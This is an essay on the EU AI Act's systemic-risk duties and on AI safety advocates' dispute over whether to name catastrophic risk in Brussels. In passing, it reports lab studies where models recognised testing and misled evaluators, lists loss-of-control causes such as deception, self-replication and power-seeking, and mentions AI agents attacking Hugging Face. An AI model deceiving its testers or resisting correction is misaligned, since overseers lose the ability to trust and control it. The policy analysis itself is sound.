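# The dispute among AI safety advocates over dropping catastrophic-risk language in Brussels

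## The rules, the advocates and the political turn after 2024

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places special duties on companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of the firmest supporters of those duties are AI safety advocates, the people and groups who work on AI policy mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. The extreme case is existential risk, the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

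Since 2024, AI safety advocates have disagreed over how much to say about catastrophic risk in Brussels. Some say little about it and defend the rules by appeal to trust, security or European sovereignty. This is called reframing, which means changing the public reason for a rule while keeping the rule the same. Others reply that the new reasons change what advocates ask for, damage their credibility and leave the rules easy to weaken. How far either side is right depends largely on what the law already covers, since advocates don't need to bring in a risk under another name if the text already includes it.

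### The systemic-risk rules

The duties apply to models "with systemic risk", a term that is narrower here than in ordinary speech. Under Article 3(65), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its AI Act website, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. And it must be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The definition therefore changes as the most advanced models improve, and it can cover a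 danger that only next year's best model poses but not one that ordinary models already pose, however serious. In another set of answers, the Commission describes systemic risks more plainly as "risks of large-scale harm".

Under the official wording on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model enters this class in one of two ways. Either technical tests and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes high-impact capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A provider whose model exceeds that threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model does not belong in the class, which the Commission then accepts or rejects.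 The text as of 27 July 2026 shows no change to this article from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act that month.

The threshold matters to the dispute because the Commission can change it without reopening the Act, and must do so when technology makes it out of date. As of May 2026, it was under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Pressure to change it has come from people who helped draft safety rules as well as from opponents of regulation. Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. In a statement on its publication, its chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would face these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and asked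 the Commission to use its tools to keep the rules on the frontier. So a call to narrow the scope does not by itself show that the caller wants weaker safety rules.

The European Commission lists four duties for providers under Article 55. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules. They must also protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and misuse. Open-source models in the class are not exempt. The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date to start enforcing compliance with fines.

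These duties make no reference to human extinction. The dangers behind them appear in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and guide their interpretation without creating duties. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page gives the full list, which begins with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal or false content. It then covers concerns that international discussions had raised by the time of drafting: deliberate misuse, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves or train other models, and control of physical systems and critical infrastructure. The same sentence includes bias, disinformation and loss of privacy. The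 largest harm the recital describes is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", rather than humanity as a whole.

The Code of Practice turns this long and rather mixed list into something a company can work through. Its Safety and Security chapter contains four "specified systemic risks":

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, from enabling attacks or accidents, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".
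- Loss of control, meaning risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- Cyber offence, meaning risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems".
- Harmful manipulation, meaning "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by persuasion, deception or personal targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who take high-stakes decisions.

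CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its summary that a company that signs the Code must always assess these four risks. The company must also look for other systemic risks. It analyses how likely and severe each risk is, then decides whether the level is acceptable by criteria it wrote down beforehand. If the level is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must complete the full process at least before it places the model on the market, and it runs lighter tests at set points during development.

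The entry on loss of control borrows most from AI safety research. It lists possible causes including misalignment with human intent or values, self-replication, deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking behaviour. An advocate who raises these subjects with a Brussels official is using the vocabulary of a document that the Commission and the member states have confirmed as an adequate way to comply with the Act. This weakens any claim that catastrophe cannot be mentioned there, but only partly. The Code is voluntary, and a provider may show compliance by other means. Its wording concerns people losing control of a model, which could be contained and temporary, whereas the advocates' deepest fear is that humanity loses control for good. Neither the recital nor the four definitions contain the words "extinction" or "catastrophe".

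Advocates also guard the Act's general systemic-risk duties closely because cutting them back would weaken most of what the Act does about the worst outcomes. *Risk without borders*, published by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish foreign-policy think tank, compares the Act with nine kinds of malicious use of AI and finds that it doesn't directly cover four of them. One of the four is bioweapons and chemical threats, and another is "intentional rogue AIs", autonomous systems that someone releases with destructive goals. The Act offers little against either beyond the systemic-risk duties.

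### Who the advocates are

The groups in this dispute differ in where they work and in how they describe their aims.

The Future of Life Institute has worked in Brussels longer than the other advocates. According to a press report carried by NEWS.am, it opened its Brussels office in mid-2021, when talks on the Commission's proposal for an AI Act were beginning. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the institute's head of EU policy, Risto Uuk, is in Brussels. (The article discloses that the institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) According to the institute's staff biography, *Risto Uuk*, he helped shape the Act's provisions on general-purpose models and systemic risk, and he runs a newsletter on the Act with more than 50,000 subscribers.

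The Future of Life Institute's descriptions of its European work are a small example of the practice in dispute, choosing different words for different readers. In the institute's *AMA*, a January 2022 question-and-answer thread for the effective altruism community, its EU team said its first priority was to "mitigate the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence". In the podcast description of Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, the first priority is to "promote the beneficial development of artificial intelligence", although that text still opens with the institute's mission of reducing "large-scale, extreme risks".

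The Centre for Future Generations has had its headquarters in Brussels since 2023, according to its *Our mission* page. Its work on advanced AI closely follows the priorities of the day. *AI Preparedness*, by Janků, Bogerd and colleagues, groups twenty policy options under three headings: building capacity for competitiveness, defending digital sovereignty and leading global governance. *Building CERN for AI*, the Centre's plan for a large European research laboratory, starts from an economic report by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, and keeps safety among the laboratory's central concerns.

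That programme has since left the Centre for Future Generations. The centre's notice, *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, says the work will continue in Arq, a foundation under Max Reddel with its own finances and management. It also says that preparing for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) "has moved from a niche concern to a mainstream priority across the European institutions". A group has an interest in reporting such success, but if the claim is even partly right, officials had become readier to hear about very powerful AI in the same years that some advocates decided to talk about it less.

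The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) is based in Paris, and its founding announcement describes a mission to reduce AI risks in France and Europe through education and information. *CV Segerie 2026*, its director's curriculum vitae (Segerie, 2026), lists a team of seven with three lines of work: French policy, implementation of the AI Act, and a campaign for binding international "red lines" on AI. Segerie says the group contributed to all three rounds of the Code of Practice and that some of its recommendations entered the final draft word for word. He also lists a role, from 2026 to 2028, as an evaluator of harmful manipulation risks for the AI Office, so CeSIA is in part a contractor to the body it lobbies. Even so, *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, an issue of CeSIA's newsletter, attacks the Commission's plans to simplify the Act as a weakening of it.

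Two other organisations, PauseAI and ControlAI, make the argument most openly, and both talk about extinction in public as a matter of policy. PauseAI campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most powerful systems. ControlAI, which did much of its early work in Britain, lobbies legislators to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A smaller group with a Brussels team, Pour Demain Europe, claims in a recruitment notice to have coordinated AI safety organisations during the drafting of the Code, "at both technical and political levels". Advocates therefore probably made at least some of their choices about what to say together.

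### The turn to competitiveness

While the Act was coming into force, growth, investment and lighter regulation became the EU's first priority. The most influential statement of this view was Draghi's 2024 report on the EU economy. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, reads the report as blaming much of Europe's weakness on inconsistent and restrictive regulation. She cites its findings that 11 percent of EU firms used AI, against a target of 75 percent by 2030, and that 73 percent of foundation models since 2017 had come from the United States and 15 percent from China. She also cites its figures for AI venture capital in 2023, which were $8 billion in the EU and $68 billion in the United States. Csernatoni doubts that rules are the main cause. She points to scarce capital, a fragmented market and dependence on American cloud companies, which hold nearly 70 percent of the European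 cloud market. Still, anyone defending a demanding rule now had to explain what it would do for the economy.

The change became obvious at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. The first summit in the series, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, had been about the safety of the most advanced models. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) recounts that in Paris, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI infrastructure, and 70 European companies pledged €150 billion more for research and development. The final declaration contained no substantial commitments on safety, although scientists had just completed an international report on the subject. Even so, the United States and Britain refused to sign, and the American delegation objected specifically to references to existential risk, the environment and a role for the United Nations. For advocates,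 this was a clear sign that the phrase "existential risk" had itself become an obstacle to agreement.

Other governments and institutions also changed their language. Kraus (2025) collects examples in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the American one later dropped "safety" from its name. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm from AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the rollout of the AI Act. The Group of Seven's statement on AI that summer did not contain the word "safety".

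Kraus attributes much of the political turn to the new Trump administration, but he also shows that the European part of it started earlier. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the Act, although France had proposed extending the Act to such models only 18 months before. Cédric O, a former French minister and a co-founder of the AI company Mistral, warned that the law "could kill Mistral". A change of government in Washington would not remove this commercial motive in Europe, which matters for any strategy of waiting for a friendlier political climate.

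Catastrophic risk also faded from speeches faster than from law. By the summer of 2025 ministers hardly mentioned it, but the Code of Practice, published five months after the Paris summit, included an entry on loss of control. The Commission's press release, quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, named "risks related to loss of control over the model" and easier development of chemical or biological weapons. Advocates who favour reframing tend to take their cue from the speeches, while their critics tend to rely on the compliance documents.

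### Trust, security and sovereignty

Three reasons have done most of the work in place of catastrophe.

The argument from trust is that people and firms will adopt AI more readily if they know someone has checked it. Csernatoni makes this argument, writing that the Act's transparency and accountability encourage the confidence that wide adoption and market growth depend on.

The security argument is that the rules help protect Europe from hostile states, criminals and terrorists who might use or steal powerful models. The Commission has moved in this direction with an action plan on AI and cybersecurity. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that the plan gives enforcement of the AI Act a role in making models with high cyber capability safe.

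The sovereignty argument is that Europe should be able to make its own decisions about a technology it mostly buys from others, and that rules, along with European computing power and models, help make this possible. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, quote Draghi's warning that Europe could become "totally dependent on AI models designed and developed abroad".

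### What there is to go on

The evidence on the dispute is uneven. The legal texts are public and exact, so readers can check which safeguards a given reason can support. Several participants have explained their positions in signed essays, which show their arguments but not how many people share them. The remaining evidence is a few press reports and one message test, a study of how people respond to different wordings of a case. A single test is weak evidence of which words persuade legislators.

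The largest gap in the evidence is private conversation. The Centre for Future Generations lists "regular private briefings to senior policymakers" among its achievements, and other groups do similar work, but there is hardly any record of what advocates say at these meetings. Outsiders cannot tell whether an organisation that never mentions extinction in its publications still discusses it freely in private or has stopped mentioning it altogether.

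## Ways of leaving catastrophic risk unsaid

Critics of reframing often call it self-censorship, and its defenders call it knowing the audience. Both labels cover very different conduct. An advocate might write "systemic risk" in a consultation paper, or she might assure an official that she has never thought about extinction. A fair objection to one of these may not apply to the other.

### Five practices and two tests

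An advocate may support the duty to test powerful models mainly because she fears that people will lose control of AI. She can leave that fear unsaid in at least five ways.

- In translation, she names the same danger in official words. She says the duty reduces systemic risk, and anyone who knows the Code of Practice can work out that this includes loss of control.
- In selection, she stresses one true reason among several. She says testing will make hospitals and banks readier to buy AI, which she believes, although it isn't why she took the job.
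- In bundling, she starts from a concern the listener already has, such as cyberattacks, and moves to catastrophe later, perhaps at another meeting.
- In silence, she asks for the duty and names no danger at all.
- In concealment, she denies or hides her main reason. Asked whether she worries about extinction, she says no.

Two tests help to tell these apart. The reader test is whether a reader could identify the author's main reason. The result can depend on how far the reader looks. An official with ten minutes sees one document, while a journalist may also look up the author's talks and articles. Officials learn mostly from the single document, but whether the author has hidden anything depends mostly on the wider record.

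The failure test is whether an advocate would still back a measure if her public reason for it turned out to be wrong. Suppose a good study found that testing does nothing for trust and that firms buy AI just as readily without it. If the advocate would then drop the testing duty, trust was her real reason. Otherwise, trust was an instrumental argument, one she chose because it persuades the listener, not because it is her main reason. This isn't dishonest in itself, since most people who support a law have several reasons and choose among them. But it is a problem when the listener can't tell, because he may spend an hour on an objection that wouldn't change her mind.

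| Practice | Reader test: could a reader identify the main reason? | Failure test: would the author still back the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Yes, if the reader knows the official term | Probably not, because the public reason and the main reason are the same danger |
| Selection | Only from what the author says elsewhere | Yes, if the stressed reason is a minor one |
| Bundling | Not at first, but yes once the author gets to catastrophe | Yes |
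| Silence | Not from the document | The author has given no reason that could fail |
| Concealment | No, because the author works to prevent it | Yes |

Outsiders can often apply the reader test themselves. The failure test is harder because it concerns what an advocate would do in circumstances that may never arise, and usually only the advocate can answer that. Candid testimony from advocates is therefore unusually valuable here, and the fullest comes from the head of CeSIA.

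### What CeSIA's director admits

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues that AI safety groups spend too much on research and too little on talking to decision-makers about catastrophic risk. He posted the essay in mid-2026 on LessWrong and the EA Forum, where people in the field mostly address one another. He tells readers to discount what he writes because he runs CeSIA, a think tank that does the kind of work he wants more of. He attributes the low awareness among officials partly to advocates censoring themselves, and writes that CeSIA has also obscured its message in public and to some extent still does.

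Segerie's main example is CeSIA's website. During a redesign, someone convinced the team to remove the page about risks. Segerie now thinks this was an error, because the group looks "a bit more institutional" without the page but loses in the long term. In a footnote, he also regrets that campaigners for the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 public appeal for international limits on AI, removed the detailed explanation of the risks from its FAQ.

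One commenter searched CeSIA's website for mentions of extinction and loss of control and found neither. The commenter imagined a legislator's assistant who hears a warning about these risks at a meeting, looks up CeSIA afterwards, and concludes that the danger can't be real, because a group that believed in it would surely have put it on the front page. Segerie replied that 99 percent of CeSIA's impact does not come from the site, which mostly helps the group gain access. He wrote that he would restore the material on risks at some point but did not consider it a priority.

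On the reader test, an assistant who looked only at the website would not learn the main reason, but one who searched slightly longer would. AI-Phi, which hosts talks on AI, advertises one in which Segerie discusses the race toward superintelligence and the widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control. On the failure test, Segerie would be very unlikely to abandon the AI Act's safety duties if some argument about child protection or consumer trust failed, because he writes that he now considers loss of control probably more urgent than biological risk.

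This is silence in one place by someone who speaks plainly elsewhere. It leans toward concealment in one respect, because CeSIA took down an existing page on the risks to protect the group's image, which is more deliberate than never having written one.

Segerie generally worries that recommendations are brittle when the officials who adopt them never learned the reason for them. He still thinks it can make sense for advocates to hold back on catastrophic risk in a first meeting, if their recommendation doesn't depend on the official understanding that risk.

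### A submission that named no risk

Segerie also describes a case in which about ten civil society groups, most of which had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, agreed to leave specific risks out of a joint submission to an international consultation. The final text referred repeatedly to a "shared understanding of unacceptable risks" but named none, not even cyberattacks.

The groups meant the letter to get them access to officials, and they feared that senior officials would dismiss it before reading the rest if it named a risk they doubted. They invited CeSIA to sign. Segerie went back and forth for two weeks and pushed for the text to name the risks. CeSIA eventually declined and sent its own submission, which named them. Segerie calls the other groups thoughtful people who made "a defensible bet about a specific audience".

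An official who read only the joint text could not have identified anyone's main reason. The failure test can't be applied, because the groups gave no reason that could turn out to be wrong. The official would have learned more by looking up the signatories, at least about those who had signed the Call. When the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2025) shared the Call on social media, the attached summary mentioned engineered pandemics and AI that far surpasses human abilities. Signing the Call shows that a group takes these dangers seriously, but it doesn't show that they are the group's main reason for working on AI. Segerie implies that they are when he writes that the joint text left out the risk "that matters most to them".

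Only Segerie's account is public. He does not identify the consultation or the groups, so outsiders cannot compare the text with his description or ask the groups what they intended.

CeSIA insists on naming the risks, but its own practice also shows how hard that is to do consistently. The reader who complained about the website quoted CeSIA's summary of its submission to a United Nations consultation in 2026. The summary lists autonomous weapons of mass destruction, biological risks, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation and child safety. It leaves out loss of control, the risk CeSIA's director finds most urgent. Segerie does not say whether this was the consultation in which CeSIA refused to sign the joint text, and the full submission may include what the summary omits. Still, the summary is the version most people will see, and its omission would be a case of selection.

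### Leahy's complaint about the International AI Safety Report

Critics also see self-censorship in documents that no advocacy group controls. In October 2025, Bengio announced the first Key Update to the International AI Safety Report, a short supplement to the scientific assessment he chairs. Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, replied that he respected the effort but found it "disheartening to see the complete absence (even downplay)" of superintelligence, existential risk and loss of control. Segerie quotes the reply as evidence that even the people closest to the problem censor themselves.

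The update makes this claim look too strong. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) highlight a small number of laboratory studies in which models recognised that they were being tested and misled evaluators about their capabilities or training objectives. They call this a challenge for "monitoring and oversight" but say it is very uncertain what it means for real use. The Code of Practice lists deception among the possible causes of loss of control, so it too covers the subject, in milder words. This is close to translation, although a minister would need some background to see why a model that fools its testers is alarming.

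The update also carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of Bengio, its chair, or of the governments that supported it. An expert panel from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD advised on it. The update endorses no policy, so the failure test has no measure to apply to.

Twelve days before the announcement, Bengio shared a newspaper interview with a headline about his concern over human extinction, and a week after it he shared a public statement on superintelligence. He seems to have kept the joint document to measured language and said the rest under his own name. He was not concealing his fear of extinction, since he had told a newspaper about it, though Leahy can reasonably object that officials will read the document and not the social media posts. The next full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out the following February with a scope narrowed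 to risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities", which does not suggest a retreat to less contentious subjects.

### Advocates who choose other words openly

Some advocates defend their choice of words in public, which makes it easy to check what their readers are told. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the EA Forum, says that catastrophic risk is important and that people should keep working on it. It argues that extinction is the wrong way to build public pressure, but praises ControlAI for using it to persuade members of parliament. Anyone who reads the post knows both the main reason and the plan for introducing it.

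A commenter on Segerie's essay gives an example of how "issue bundling" could work. Many people worry that AI systems are racist. The commenter complains that safety advocates tend to answer that their real concern is superintelligence, which sounds as if they don't care about racism. They could instead agree, and add that developers can't reliably control how their systems behave even when they want to remove the racism. This would introduce the problem of control through a harm the listener already recognises. Segerie is open to this approach and mentions a 2025 report by the Seismic Foundation in its favour, though he knows of almost no other systematic work on it.

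Bundling works only if the advocate reaches the later step, and Segerie has seen that fail to happen. In his meetings, Anthropic's Mythos model, known for its hacking ability, made ministers' staff more attentive to cyber risk, but "people stopped there". An advocate who begins with cyberattacks and gets no further has in effect practised selection, even if she intended to go on.

American groups made similar choices in February 2025, just after Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Tech Brew asked several safety groups for comment for its article *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns*, and some replied in terms that suited the Trump administration. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute spoke of both a "strategic advantage over China" and "preventing catastrophic risks" in the same reply.

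In his reply, Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund gave only reasons the administration would like. He recommended export controls on chips and federal support for American chip production, saying both would serve safety and match the administration's "commitment to innovation". He did not say what dangers he feared, although the Center for AI Safety was already well known for a 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

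Krovi's reply also differs from the Brussels cases in the measures it proposes. Reframing changes the argument for a rule but keeps the rule, whereas Krovi proposes subsidies for chip factories, which are not a rule about testing dangerous models. He may have wanted the subsidies all along or picked them because they suited the moment. Two short statements to a reporter are not enough to tell which, and they don't show what either group told the administration in private.

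### How common is it?

These cases show that advocates sometimes leave out catastrophic risk on purpose. Segerie claims more broadly that "almost all" the think tanks whose members discuss existential risk freely with him obscure their message in public. He doesn't name them or say how many there are. His claim still carries some weight, because he took part in these conversations and includes his own organisation in the criticism. But people who speak freely to a well-known advocate of candour may not be typical of their profession, and "obscure" could mean anything from rewording the message to concealing it. Readers can't check either point without the think tanks' names.

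In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) also argues that most AI policy organisations worry about respectability when the real obstacle is that politicians have never heard of the danger. Alfour devised ControlAI's plan for briefing legislators directly about extinction, so like Segerie he is defending his own strategy. Because both campaign for bluntness, their agreement is weaker support than one neutral observer's account would be.

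Segerie mentions a practice that could make both tests give the wrong result. An organisation that believes in the risks but won't name them can host an event and invite a researcher who will. He praises AI Safety Connect, which ran large events alongside the international AI summits, for getting policymakers to sit through a talk by Roman Yampolskiy, a researcher who puts the chance of doom at 99.999 percent. A search of the host's publications might find nothing about extinction, even though its guests had heard about it at length.

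The only figures on how often organisations mention catastrophe come from written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the UN, the General Assembly set up this yearly meeting in August 2025 and opened it to all member states. Its first session was due in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CeSIA collected 1,534 of the submissions invited before that session and searched them for exact strings of text. Segerie reports that "cyber" appeared in 518, about 34 percent. Only 32 mentioned biological risk, 15 contained "superintelligence", 15 contained "artificial general intelligence", and one contained "takeover". He concluded that almost nobody talks about existential risk, and put the share at under 1 percent.

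A commenter objected that this was misleading, since a submission can discuss AI escaping human control without using any of those words. The commenter had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every submission for concerns about loss of control or severe misalignment, and it found them in 108, or 7 percent. One of these came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns openly of extinction. The sentence quoted from its submission describes systems that their developers "cannot reliably predict, audit, or correct", which a search for "takeover" or "superintelligence" would not find.

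Segerie accepted that the search for "takeover" had been too narrow and added the 7 percent figure to the essay. He kept the lower figure for existential risk in the strict sense. He used another Claude model to go through 64 submissions that CeSIA's software had tagged as being about AI that pursues its own goals. About nine of them, or 0.6 percent of all submissions, mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence.

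The two figures measure different things, so both can be roughly right, but neither is very reliable. Segerie and the commenter both used language models to sort the texts, and neither reports checking a sample by hand. Segerie's count of nine also covers only the 64 tagged submissions, so it would miss any warning of extinction in the other 1,470.

In a note added after the correction, Segerie writes that the low number, "even among the actors most predisposed to raise it", is itself the self-censorship he describes. The larger problem is that this doesn't follow, because most of these respondents were not AI safety advocates and had no unspoken fear to hold back. The Global Digital Rights Coalition's (2026) members include Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and the Media Foundation for West Africa, which work mainly on digital rights and free expression. The Institute for Human Rights and Business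 did take up the theme of safe, secure and trustworthy AI in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), but alongside human rights, transparency and human oversight.

Other respondents considered catastrophic risk and openly rejected it as a subject. Joanna Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, asked for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". In a joint submission, the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative (CCG and GNI, 2026) wanted the Dialogue to "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity".

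An advocate who answered the form's questions as written could also easily have completed it without mentioning extinction. The questions covered what would make the Dialogue a success, which themes deserved priority, how the meetings should run and whose voices were missing, with a limit of 300 words per answer. There was a question about emerging issues, but none about which dangers respondents feared most.

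A word count settles little in the case of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), one of the few respondents known to be active in Brussels. In its *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, CFG identifies the central problem as the "ungoverned transfer of autonomy from humans" to systems that are opaque and hard to reverse. This could be another way of saying "loss of control". CFG says military uses carry the highest immediate risk, and it worries about decisions that later generations can't undo. But it applies the same phrase to classrooms, clinics and workplaces, where the concern is that software shapes how people think and decide. CFG doesn't explain why it chose the phrase, and the text leaves unclear whether catastrophe is the main reason for its concern, one of many reasons or not a reason at all.

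All of this evidence comes from outside Brussels or from people describing other settings. The UN consultation drew answers from around the world about a meeting with no power over the AI Act, and Segerie's account of the joint submission concerns an international body that he does not name. He gives no figure for Brussels alone, but guesses that perhaps five people in France regularly meet policymakers and journalists about these risks. He doubts that adding those in Brussels who are willing to speak candidly would make the number much higher.

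## The case for arguing in terms Brussels already accepts

Advocates who leave catastrophic risk unsaid have a serious argument for doing so. They want the EU to keep its duties on powerful models and enforce them, and they think talk of extinction makes that less likely. As premises, the argument runs:

1. Officials and the public discount talk of catastrophe.
2. Reasons that officials already accept, such as trust, security and sovereignty, can win the same rules.
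3. A rule protects people whatever its supporters' motives.

So advocates should lead with the accepted reasons.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the third premise. A test that catches a dangerous model will catch it whether legislators required the test because they feared extinction or because they wanted hospitals to buy more software. If an advocate insists on her own reason and loses the vote, her frankness makes nobody safer. The conclusion is also modest, since it concerns only what to say first and leaves her free to raise catastrophe at a later meeting or in a signed essay.

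Each premise faces a strong objection, though. How far people discount a warning depends on who gives it and what has happened lately, so premise 1 may be true of a campaigner in 2025 and false of a chief executive a year later. The objection to premise 2 is that a reason supports only the parts of a rule that serve it, so a different reason may lead to a different rule. The objection to premise 3 is that officials still have to interpret, enforce and sometimes amend a rule after it becomes law, and the reasons they heard for it will probably influence how they do so.

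Premise 1 matters most, because advocates would hardly need other reasons if their own were persuasive. It contains one claim about the public and another about officials, and the evidence for the two is very different.

### Eighteen messages and 1,063 Americans

The message test concerns the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues published it in November 2025 in a preprint, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for the communications agency Blue State, the Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to reach the public about AI risk.

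Famous scientists have warned of extinction from AI since 2023 and the press has covered them widely, but no mass movement has followed. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when news coverage linked a teenager's suicide to a chatbot. Some advocates of dropping this language offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

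For the test, they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States through online panels on 20 and 21 October 2025, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, and kept them close in length so that longer ones would have no advantage.

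The method was maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random, and picked the strongest and weakest as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. If the four messages concern jobs, children, weapons and extinction, and a respondent picks jobs as strongest and extinction as weakest, those two picks settle five of the six possible pairings, leaving only the order of children and weapons unknown. Each respondent saw each message about three times, and the whole sample saw each one roughly 3,500 times, which is enough to place all 18 on one scale.

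The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as weakest from the number of times they picked it as strongest. Because people must pick one strongest and one weakest message in each question, they can't give every message full marks, as they could on an ordinary rating scale. But this also makes the scores relative, so some message would come last even if all 18 moved people strongly.

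Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. The three messages about children had the most similar scores, so the theme seems to work regardless of wording. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Respondents more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as the weakest, and existential risk had the lowest average. Theme mattered more than style, although for jobs and children, stating the risk directly did better than storytelling or appealing to what other people think.

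The abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", a claim repeated on the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* page. In the detailed results, however, the theme ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The result for weapons matters more in Brussels because the Code of Practice includes biological and nuclear attacks made easier by AI among its four specified risks. Such an attack would be a catastrophe, yet this theme came third of six, ahead of inequality and mental health. The test is therefore evidence against talking about extinction, or at least against the three sentences used to represent it, but not against talking about catastrophe in general. An advocate could reasonably decide from these results to speak plainly about engineered pandemics and leave out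 superintelligence.

Three sentences are also a weak basis for judging a theme. The mental health theme would have averaged zero without one first-person line about AI as a therapist, which did very badly. A single well-written warning about extinction might likewise have raised the average for its theme.

Even the winning message, about jobs, may prompt few people to write to parliament. In focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter, and many thought it was their own responsibility to retrain.

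Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60 percent of respondents say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Seismic's own survey of June 2025, with about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, found 57 percent concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Concern about loss of control is therefore about as widespread as concern about the subjects that scored well. What people would do about these concerns seems to differ, and perhaps also how likely they think each outcome is, since Trippenbach and colleagues cite other surveys in which the public considers catastrophe unlikely.

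The paper addresses an awkward counterexample in a footnote. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though nuclear war also threatens extinction. The paper's explanation is that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War, whereas an AI takeover has no such precedent.

This is a fair reply, but it implies that the public's resistance could weaken once people have real incidents to picture. The fieldwork took place nine months before July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's technology attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That September, *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) described talk of "existential" risk as having gone mainstream. The test might produce the same ranking if repeated, but it would be unwise to assume so.

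### How much of this carries over to Brussels

The paper suggests that inflation and high living costs in the United States probably raised the score for jobs. Europeans seem more relaxed about AI's effect on work. In a 2025 Eurobarometer survey cited in the paper, over 60 percent viewed AI and robots at work positively and more than 70 percent thought they improved productivity, while 84 percent wanted the technology managed carefully. That last figure seems to fit the argument from trust better than it fits fear of unemployment.

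The list of themes is a bigger problem for anyone applying the test to the dispute in Brussels. It leaves out trust and European sovereignty, and its closest theme to security is weapons. The test found that Americans prefer hearing about jobs and children to hearing about extinction, but that doesn't show whether a Commission official would prefer hearing about sovereignty.

It also measured what people said would move them, not what they did. The authors have a stake in the result, because their organisations work on messages of this kind and it supports the approach they recommend. To their credit, they acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger brought people like themselves into the field, and they suspect that such people are unusual in being able to hear such a warning and act on it. They also admit that they took their psychological explanations from research on other subjects,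 without direct evidence that the same mechanisms operate for AI.

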